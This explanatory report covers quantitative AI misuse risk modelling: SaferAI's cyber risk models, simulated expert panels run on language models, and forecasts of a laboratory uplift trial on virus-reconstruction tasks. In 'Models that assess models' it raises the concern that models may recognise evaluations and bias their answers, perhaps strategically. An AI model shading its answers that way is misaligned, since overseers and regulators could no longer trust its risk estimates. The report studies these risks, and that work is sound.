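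## Carrying the estimates through a risk model

The Cybench pilot covered one step of one type of cyberattack. To estimate the damage from whole attacks, an analyst also needs figures for the other steps, the number of attackers and the losses, and a rule for combining them. Murray and colleagues of SaferAI published a method for this in December 2025, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine types of attack. The method uses a risk model, which breaks a harmful event down into parts and gives each part its own estimate. For a cyberattack, it splits the frequency in the earlier risk formula into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes:

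expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

### From a list of scenarios to a simulation

The method has six stages. SaferAI first chose nine scenarios from the 560 possible combinations of its listed attackers, targets and attack types. They range from amateurs diverting a company's invoice payments to a state's best hackers stealing weapons designs. SaferAI then divided each attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers.

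The third stage sets the baseline risk. SaferAI collected figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and one expert reviewed each baseline. The figures are unreliable because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Murray and colleagues tested the review by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in one baseline, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, but they had warned him that some values might be false, which makes the result less reassuring. For one step, they had changed 50% to 85% and he suggested 60%, so the false figure may still have raised his estimate.

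In the last three stages, SaferAI chose a benchmark for each part of the risk model, asked experts to estimate that part for AI models at several levels on the benchmark, and combined the answers in a simulation.

### Placing a real AI model on the scale

SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them (40 flaws according to the study's main text, 47 according to its ranking). It tests AI models on finding, exploiting and repairing these flaws, and SaferAI used the results for finding them, the hardest of the three tasks.

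As in the pilot, the experts assumed that a given task was the hardest the model could solve. The pilot didn't define "could solve", but Murray and colleagues define it as succeeding more than nine times in ten. This definition is clear, but real models don't fit it well.

BountyBench has no solving times to rank its tasks by, so SaferAI had a language model rank them by difficulty in four ways and merged the lists. In the best result SaferAI knew of in October 2025, the tested model found five flaws, with up to three attempts at each. Counting from the easiest task, these were at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. SaferAI then took the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105), and treated the tested model as able to solve those 14 tasks and nothing harder. The model had solved only two of those 14,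 along with three much harder tasks.

On Cybench, SaferAI judged that the best model could solve tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 45 minutes. But the human experts had considered only five Cybench tasks, and the longest of those under 45 minutes had taken people 11 minutes. Their estimates for "current" AI therefore describe a weaker model than the one SaferAI had in mind.

### How small differences multiply

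SaferAI assumes that an attempt succeeds only if every step does. With three steps and a benchmark level B, the product rule gives

P(success | B) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded, B) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2 succeeded, B)

If attackers can try two independent ways to achieve a step, and these work with probabilities p and q, the probability that they achieve the step is 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q). For example, if the probabilities are 30% and 20%, the attackers have a 44% chance of achieving the step.

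In this invented example, two experts consider an attack with three steps at two benchmark levels:

| | Baseline | Expert A, lower level | Expert B, lower level | Expert A, higher level | Expert B, higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Step 1 | 50% | 55% | 52% | 70% | 60% |
| Step 2 | 25% | 30% | 26% | 50% | 35% |
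| Step 3 | 40% | 45% | 42% | 60% | 50% |
| All three steps | 5% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 21% | 10.5% |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2m | $2m | $2.5m | $2m |
| Expected damage per year | $4m | $8.9m | $4.5m | $47.3m | $11.6m |

At the higher level, A's probabilities are only 10 to 15 percentage points above B's at each step, but multiplied together they make an attempt twice as likely to succeed. Her figures for actors, attempts and damage are also somewhat higher, so her expected damage is four times his. Small differences compound further in longer chains. An expert whose estimates are 10% too high at each of ten steps will overstate the probability of success by a factor of 2.6.

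This makes it difficult to choose how finely to divide an attack. Murray and colleagues favour small steps because experts can judge them more easily and match them to a benchmark. They also warn that experts may each imagine a different route through the attack, so that the combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen.

### Fitting the ranges and drawing from them

The example uses single numbers, but SaferAI's experts gave ranges, and SaferAI fits a distribution to each range. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose A's best guess for step 2 at the higher level is 50%, with a 90% range of 30% to 70%. A beta distribution with both parameters set to 8 fits this estimate, because it peaks at 50% and has 5% of its probability below 30% and 5% above 70%. Usually the fit is only approximate, because the distribution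 has two parameters and the expert gave three numbers.

Quantities such as the number of actors have no natural upper limit. For these SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a form of the beta distribution that runs from a lowest value a to a highest value b and peaks at the best guess m. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If A's best guess is 12 actors and the fitted distribution runs from 6 to 36, the mean is 15, as shown in the table. A longer upper tail therefore raises the expected damage even if the best guess stays the same.

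In each draw, a Monte Carlo simulation takes a random value for every part of the risk model from one expert's distributions and multiplies these values together. The results of many draws form a distribution of expected damage.

Each draw takes all its values from one expert because an expert who expects AI to help a lot with one step often expects it to help a lot with the other steps too. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each of the six parts in the example, about 97% of draws would mix A's and B's figures and represent neither expert's view. High and low values would partly cancel, and the mean at the higher level would be $24 million instead of $29 million.

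### Nine experts on ransomware

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten parts to estimate and five benchmark tasks for each, every expert had to give about 50 best guesses, each with a range and written reasons, and revise them after a workshop. SaferAI estimates the work at weeks or months. It had shortened the list of parts by leaving out steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

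The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that this could be because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 100%. But the experts also disagreed for substantive reasons. Some expected AI to bring in new criminals, while others thought that the main barrier to joining a ransomware group was being accepted by it, which takes money and reputation more than technical skill. Many also found it hard to judge from hacking tasks whether AI would make victims more likely to pay, and a better hacking benchmark wouldn't settle this or the disagreement about new criminals.

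SaferAI also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it correlated the width of their ranges with how far their best guesses were from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as confident when far from the group as when close to it. This expert may have been overconfident, or may have known something the others didn't. A high correlation doesn't prove good judgement either, because a harder question can both widen an expert's range and increase the group's disagreement.

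The panel's answers produced a heavily skewed distribution of total damage. The mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated values because a minority of very high draws raised it substantially. Reporting only the mean would hide the skew.

### Results for the nine scenarios

AI at the level SaferAI treated as current in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were even higher for an AI model that solves every task on both benchmarks, a level Claude Mythos Preview has now reached on Cybench. The results for eight of the scenarios come entirely from language models playing the part of experts.

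SaferAI had selected only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the count of seven out of nine can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the expected damage fell. SaferAI gives two explanations. In the simulated experts' assessments, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The experts' ranges with AI were also often narrower and more symmetrical than their baseline ranges, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. For example, if the baseline damage per attack has a best guess of $2 million and a fitted range of $1 million to $20 million, the mean is $4.8 million. If the estimate with AI has a best guess of $2.5 million and a fitted range of $1.5 million to $4 million, the mean is $2.6 million.

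To see which factor contributes most to a change, SaferAI compares logarithms, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add up:

share of a factor = ln(value with AI ÷ baseline value) ÷ sum of these logarithms, ignoring minus signs

In the invented example, expert A's estimates at the higher level make success 4.2 times as likely, and this increase accounts for 58% of the change. The numbers of actors and attempts account for 16% each, and damage for 9%. In SaferAI's results, no factor dominated across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per actor was never the largest. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so much of it would remain even if a trial measured the probability of success exactly.

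SaferAI recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. It considers them illustrative and useful mainly for comparisons, such as which defences to prioritise. Even comparisons need care, because the direction of a result can depend on how wide the simulated experts' ranges are.

### A network designed for thresholds

A regulator may need to know whether a risk exceeds a limit. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Murray and colleagues want to support claims such as "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but their simulation doesn't quite support them. It varies the averages that the experts are unsure about but leaves out random variation from year to year. If all the experts were certain that a $10 billion attack happens once a century on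 average, every draw would give expected damages of $100 million a year. The simulation would put the probability of exceeding $1 billion at zero, although in any year there would be about a 1% chance of losing $10 billion.

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with another proposal led by Jackson, which starts from the limit. This proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, with probabilities attached to each variable. SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but SaferAI simplified them so much that they can give little more than the overall probability of success. Jackson's network includes more of the connections and treats defences as separate variables. It is meant to give a measurable probability that a threat has crossed a limit, which could then trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit.

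However, the network needs many more estimates. A variable that depends on three yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of their eight combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. SaferAI's experts already found 50 estimates burdensome. The arrows also can't form a loop, so without extensions the network can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. People behind both proposals wrote the comparison, so it is well informed but not independent. They expect the field to need several kinds of risk model, because checking whether a risk exceeds a limit is a different task from finding out which defence works best.

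### Linked steps, adapting defenders and missing attacks

Jackson and colleagues object that most current risk models treat their parts as independent, which is rarely justified. The product rule is exact even without independence if each expert assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but experts can easily fail to do this. Suppose attackers succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time against poorly defended companies and 20% of the time against well-defended ones, and there are equally many of both. The average for each step is 50%, and an expert who gives that figure for all three steps gets 12.5% for the whole attack. The right answer is 26%, because most attackers who get past the first step are inside a poorly defended company. The correct conditional estimates are 50%, 68% and 76%.

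SaferAI replies that tying every step to a benchmark level captures part of the connection between steps, since a better AI model raises the estimates for all of them together. Modelling the rest explicitly would require many more estimates, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues accept that estimating all these connections might add more uncertainty than it removes. This is a fair reason to keep the steps simple, but a weaker one for ignoring connections with the other factors. Easier attacks should attract more attackers, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this out.

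Assuming independence also makes the final range too narrow. Suppose an expert's 90% range for each of six factors runs from half her central figure to double it. If her errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the product runs from about a fifth of its central figure to five times it. If a single misjudgement about AI pushes all six errors in the same direction, the range runs from 1/64 of the central figure to 64 times it. Drawing all the values from one expert preserves the differences between experts, but it doesn't account for this correlation between one expert's errors.

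Another objection is that the risk models assume attackers get better AI while defenders stay as they were. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* replies that attackers will probably adopt AI faster, and that modellers can add new defences later. This is plausible for AI models already in use, but less convincing for those at the higher benchmark level, because defenders may have had them for a while before attackers do. Modellers could include the defenders' reactions, which would require many more estimates, or replace the risk models frequently. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and her co-authors ran doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

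The nine scenarios also leave out many attacks, especially those that only AI makes possible. If nobody carries out a type of attack today, its baseline is zero, so experts can't estimate how many times larger it will become. Murray and colleagues argue that such attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but they have no data to check this.

Because of such gaps, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound couldn't show that an AI model is safe to release, but it could still help in choosing between defences, since two risk models can give different estimates of the damage in dollars while identifying the same defence as the one that would prevent the most damage. SaferAI's figures may not be lower bounds, because SaferAI assumes that defenders don't adapt and that attackers have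 full access to the AI model, which both raise the estimates.

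## Replacing the panel with language models

SaferAI's human experts each had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, and developers release AI models faster than anyone can convene such panels. Some researchers have therefore given the experts' job to language models. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *Scalable Delphi*, a February 2026 paper they later extended. The exercise took 11 minutes and cost about $11, whereas a three-round Delphi with people typically takes three to four months.

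### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz use one language model for every role. They give it the question, the evidence a human expert would get, and a persona, a short description of the expert to imitate. Their five cyber personas are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The model produces each persona's estimate, with written reasons, in a separate conversation.

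The rounds then follow the usual Delphi pattern. The same model also serves as mediator, writing the anonymous summary of estimates and arguments. The final answer is the plain average.

Organisers can do things with a simulated panel that would be impossible with people. They can start a fresh conversation for every question, so that earlier answers don't anchor later ones. They can also remove one piece of evidence and rerun the whole panel to see how much it affected the answers.

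SaferAI used a simpler version for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, with five personas run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt makes the model break the benchmark task into steps, give a first estimate and consider what its range implies before it answers. SaferAI ran only one round, because a second round hadn't noticeably changed the quality of the estimates in early trials.

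### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody can check a simulated panel's estimates of harm against the truth, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on published scores from Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (a benchmark of 1,507 software flaws). They hid each AI system's score in turn and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores and short descriptions of the systems. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlations between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

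A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, since estimates that are always 20 points too high correlate perfectly with the truth. On Cybench, however, the average error was also small, at 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1.

The simple rules the panel had to beat were weak. On BountyBench, averaging the other systems' scores on the same type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. On the other two benchmarks, the rule predicted each hidden score as the average of the remaining systems' scores. This always gives a correlation of −1, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest.

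The second test was whether the estimates improve with better evidence. On Cybench, the correlation was about zero or below when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the systems and the benchmark, and above 0.85 with full information. On BountyBench, where three scores per system already reveal a pattern, the gain was smaller, from about 0.82 to above 0.92. Knowing which systems were involved helped more than knowing the benchmark.

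These two tests show that the models use relevant information and can place an AI system among similar ones, but estimating how many more criminals would attempt ransomware is a different task. It isn't clear how an estimate of harm should respond to evidence, since the two groups in the Cybench pilot reacted so differently to harder puzzles. The tests also seem to have skipped the discussion between personas. On BountyBench, Lorenz and Fritz made 600 calls to each model, exactly enough for each of five personas to estimate each of 30 hidden scores once at each of four levels of information.

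### Agreement with human panels

For the third test, Lorenz and Fritz gave the Cybench pilot's questions to simulated panels. The pilot's two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from group A's. Lorenz and Fritz stress that this is closer than the two groups were to each other, but that standard is easy to meet, because someone who always answered halfway between the groups would be 8.3 points from both.

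GPT-5.1's estimates must also have differed from group B's by at least 11.6 points on average (16.6 − 5.0). Their closeness to group A's estimates doesn't settle the disagreement between the two groups. Opus 4.1's risk estimates were even higher, and differed from group A's by 12.8 points.

SaferAI's ransomware study allows a broader comparison, because both teams compared simulated panels with the same nine human experts. Fritz co-authored both papers, so they aren't fully independent. For probabilities, the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These figures are multiplied together, so if the simulated figures for actors, attempts and damage are each half the human ones, the expected damage is one eighth of the human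 estimate. In SaferAI's results, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in places more than ten times the simulated ones.

Lorenz and Fritz also found good agreement on probabilities and poor agreement on quantities, but their two models erred in different ways. These are the panels' final medians for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark task, with the total attempts worked out from them:

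| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's estimates imply 13 times as many attacks as the human experts' estimates, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts, which ran on another Claude model, mostly gave lower quantities than the humans. An analyst therefore can't correct simulated panels with one standard adjustment. The written reasons don't help much either, because Lorenz and Fritz's two panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market about equally often but attached very different numbers to them. Nobody knows which numbers are right, since the human medians come from nine people's opinions.

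SaferAI's simulated experts also differed less from one another than the humans did. The humans' combined distribution of total risk had a longer upper tail for more capable AI, but the simulated distribution did not. This is a serious weakness because the upper tail adds so much to the expected damage. SaferAI acknowledges that its simulated results, which cover eight of the nine scenarios, may systematically underestimate the total risk.

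The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for an AI model that could solve a harder task, although the prompt stated it could solve all the easier ones too. SaferAI suggests that they may have responded to how relevant a task was to the attack, or that the difficulty ranking was wrong. The human experts' totals rose steadily with task difficulty, but these experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to raise their answers each time.

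Lorenz and Fritz found the same weakness outside AI risk when they used two language models to repeat a 2019 expert study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 with high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In all three comparisons, the simulated panels matched people best near known baselines and worst on distant extrapolations, where risk assessors most need help.

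### Five personas with one source of error

Giving a single model several personas adds little independent judgement, so agreement among the personas is a poor measure of certainty. On the ransomware questions, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the personas on one model differed by 0.5 points, but the two models still differed by 4.4.

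The earlier formula for correlated errors implies that averaging improves such a panel's estimate only slightly. If each persona's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five personas reduces the standard deviation to 9.6 points. Averaging five experts with independent errors of the same size would reduce it to 4.5 points.

One question shows how the discussion can make a shared error worse. The ransomware worksheet said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts correctly took the question to be about the $550,000 figure. But with each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The one Opus 4.1 persona that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1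 persona kept its figure and explained the confusion.

When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. A human panel asked again would almost certainly have remembered its first answers. Organisers could therefore use simulated panels to find ambiguous questions before they ask people. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging the uncertainty of the estimates by the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models.

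### Weighting language models by their record

Analysts who use several language models can also weight them by past performance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, from July 2026, Jiawei Zheng and Jiazhen Zhang tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each model gave a probability for every answer. Zheng and Zhang used 20% of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the other 80% to test the combined answers, and repeated this with five random splits.

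They call the method Cooke weighting, but it doesn't use Cooke's calibration and information scores. For each subject, the weight is

w ∝ exp(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This is much gentler than the classical model. Applied to three leading models' overall results on MMLU-Pro, the formula would give Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 41% of the weight, Gemini 3 Flash 35% and GPT-5.4 24%. It also rewards knowing the answer, which Cooke's calibration score doesn't do directly.

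These are the shares of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly, first by those three models and then with four more models, mostly weaker ones, added:

| | Three models | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| One weight per model | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Separate weights per subject | 88.0% | 87.8% |

Weighting mostly offset the harm from adding weaker models, but using the best model alone would have worked about as well. On the easier MMLU, though, the weighted panel of seven beat the best single model, 94.3% to 93.5%. Combining models also reduced confident mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, the best model was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% for the weighted panel of seven. Equal weights did just as well on this measure, so the benefit came from averaging rather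 than the weighting.

The weights helped most against experts that fail in one subject. Zheng and Zhang supplemented the three real models with five artificial experts that gave confident wrong answers on economics. Accuracy in economics was then 67% with equal weights and 89% with separate weights per subject.

Language models could ease one of the main problems with performance weights, which is the small number of calibration questions. A human panel typically answers ten, while language models can answer hundreds, though the answers would have to be absent from their training data. Nobody has shown, for models or for human experts, that a good record on questions with known answers carries over to estimates of harm. Weighting also cannot remove an error that all the models share.

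### Models that assess models

Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that the method is circular, because the tool that estimates the risk is built from the technology whose risk is in question. In SaferAI's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score set the level of "current" AI on Cybench, and the same model then played the experts who estimated how much AI at each level would help criminals. If its training had led it to understate what AI can do, the estimates would be too low, and nothing within the simulation would reveal the error. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may become better at recognising evaluations, which could bias their answers, even strategically.

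Circularity doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong. SaferAI's prompts described a hypothetical AI model, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't openly assessing itself. Analysts can also compare answers from several developers' models. Human experts employed by an AI company have a conflict of interest too, and people still consult them. These points address bias in one company's model fairly well, but not blind spots that all language models share, which only outside evidence can reveal. Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't want to exclude simulated ones, but they call for rigorous validation and human oversight.

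Another problem is that a model may seem to reason well because it has read the answers in its training data. Lorenz and Fritz's first argument against memorisation, that accuracy on Cybench was low without system names, is weak because a model can't recall a system's score without knowing which system it is. Their later checks are better. When they asked the models to state Cybench scores from memory, the average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points, about three to four times those of the simulated panels. For systems whose results appeared after a model's training data ended, the panels' errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

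The Cybench pilot and the ransomware study also appeared after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Later models may have been trained on both, in which case their agreement with those experts would prove little. Testing each new generation of simulated experts will therefore require new human panels, or at least panels whose results are unpublished, which reduces the savings from using models instead.

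Even an accurate simulated panel might not persuade a regulator. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of its estimates, because human experts have an institutional standing that software lacks. They suggest combining human experts with the simulated panel, which SaferAI did in a limited way by asking one cybersecurity expert to look for implausible values among the simulated estimates. But a reviewer who sees a number first may anchor on it, as SaferAI's test with falsified baselines suggested. It would be safer to run several language models on every question, then ask people for independent estimates where the models disagree most and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample would help catch cases where the models agree on a wrong answer.

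## What happened when panels forecast uplift trials

One way to check a panel, human or simulated, is to have it forecast an experiment's result before anyone knows it. The clearest case is the laboratory trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran with novices between June and August 2025. Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to forecast them.

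### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Hong and colleagues report that an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with both the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The AI models ran without their safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

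The five tasks resembled steps in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues preregistered the main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well about three times in four.

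Nine successes are too few to reveal a moderate effect. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

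The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. Active Site reports that the AI group did better on four of the five, by 3 to 14 percentage points, and slightly worse on the fifth (16% against 18%). The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), and 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). The second estimate is above 1 even though fewer people with AI than without it completed all three, because the model also uses data from the tasks where the AI group did better. They had not planned this analysis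 in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed every step except the last step of one task. Active Site's summary counts 17 steps instead of 22, with the same exception. The steps within a task aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Allowing for this, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

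### The forecasts

Parry and colleagues asked their respondents what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The expected gain in this table is the difference between the two median forecasts:

| | Internet only | With AI | Expected gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
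| Assumption in the trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected AI to help.

The panel's error was much worse for the AI group. If 27% of novices with AI could complete the tasks, about 21 of the 77 would typically finish, and four or fewer would finish in only about one in a million trials. But if the true rate without AI was 12%, as the panel expected, five or fewer of the 76 would finish in 9% of trials. Chance could therefore explain the result in the internet-only group, but not in the AI group.

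Whether the panel also misjudged the effect of AI depends on how we measure the effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates between the groups runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, which excludes the panel's expected gain of 15 points. But the panel's medians also imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio is just inside Hong and colleagues' range of 0.69 to 2.35. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the panel overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but weaker evidence that it overestimated how much AI multiplies their chances. A risk model that multiplies a baseline by an uplift factor uses the ratio, which the trial estimated imprecisely.

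The same distinction affects which experts look most accurate. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, which is true of the success rates. But the virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated, while the superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2. The virologists' close match may be a coincidence, and a ratio of two medians isn't the same as the median of each person's ratio. None of the comparisons between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, although the groups' order stayed the same in more than 75% of the resampled datasets.

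People who knew the field still made large errors. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but their planning figures for both groups were further from the result than the full panel's medians. They also expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. People who do laboratory work every day may find it difficult to judge which parts a beginner will struggle with.

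### How the result changed the panel's risk estimates

Active Site also wanted respondents to state in advance how the trial's result would change their estimates of biological risk. Parry and colleagues published such estimates for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did while the internet-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in the success rate therefore raised the median estimate only about fourfold. One reason could be that "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether AI helps beginners. An attacker would also need much more than the skills the trial tested.

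Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the real result and asked them again about the risk in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 (40%) lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had forecast the trial best reacted similarly, with six lowering their estimates and the group's median falling from 0.18% to 0.10%.

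The actual median risk estimate fell by a third, less than the hypothetical answers suggest. In the hypothetical repeat, a drop from 25% to 5%, roughly the gap between the panel's forecast and the real result, would cut the estimated risk by more than half, from 0.7% to 0.3%.

The respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent. A disappointing result for models from 2025 is weaker evidence about the risk in 2028 than the same result would be for models from 2026. Respondents didn't dismiss the trial, since they sharply lowered the probability they gave to novices being able to reconstruct a virus, but they may have thought that this ability contributed little to the total risk. Or people may change their minds less than they expect to. The medians don't show which explanation is right, because they don't track whether each respondent changed her forecast as she had said she would.

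The trial may not have caused the whole change either. By the second survey, respondents had also seen one another's forecasts. Their estimates of the outbreak risk became much more similar, which Parry and colleagues attribute to both kinds of information. A study could separate the two effects by showing a random half of the panel only the trial result and the other half both the result and the forecasts.

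Respondents also revised their forecasts for later trials, and now expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. Before the first trial, the medians of the virologists and the superforecasters had been 24 percentage points apart. The new forecasts are close to the only result available, and they will be too low if newer models help novices much more.

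### Why novices gained more at a computer

Another study from February 2026 found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

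The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the success rates. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to about 17%. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, everyone had received the research paper that the task relied on, which probably left less for AI to add. Four benchmarks had scores from human experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

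Ten of the study's participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order, and all the participants knew whether they had AI. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for the whole difference from the laboratory trial. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference either, since both studies used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

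The main difference is what participants had to do. On a written test, a novice can submit the model's answer as her own. About four in five participants with AI reported getting direct answers to key questions, and those who deferred more to the AI tended to score better. On most benchmarks, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices it was helping. In the laboratory, a novice had to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups there rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn a technique better by watching it than by reading about it.

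The participants in the computer study also started with a precise question, whereas participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical terms that a beginner might not know. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem.

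Another possible explanation is that the models often gave bad advice in the laboratory trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Participants first planned the task by choosing their materials and method, which needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people who had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

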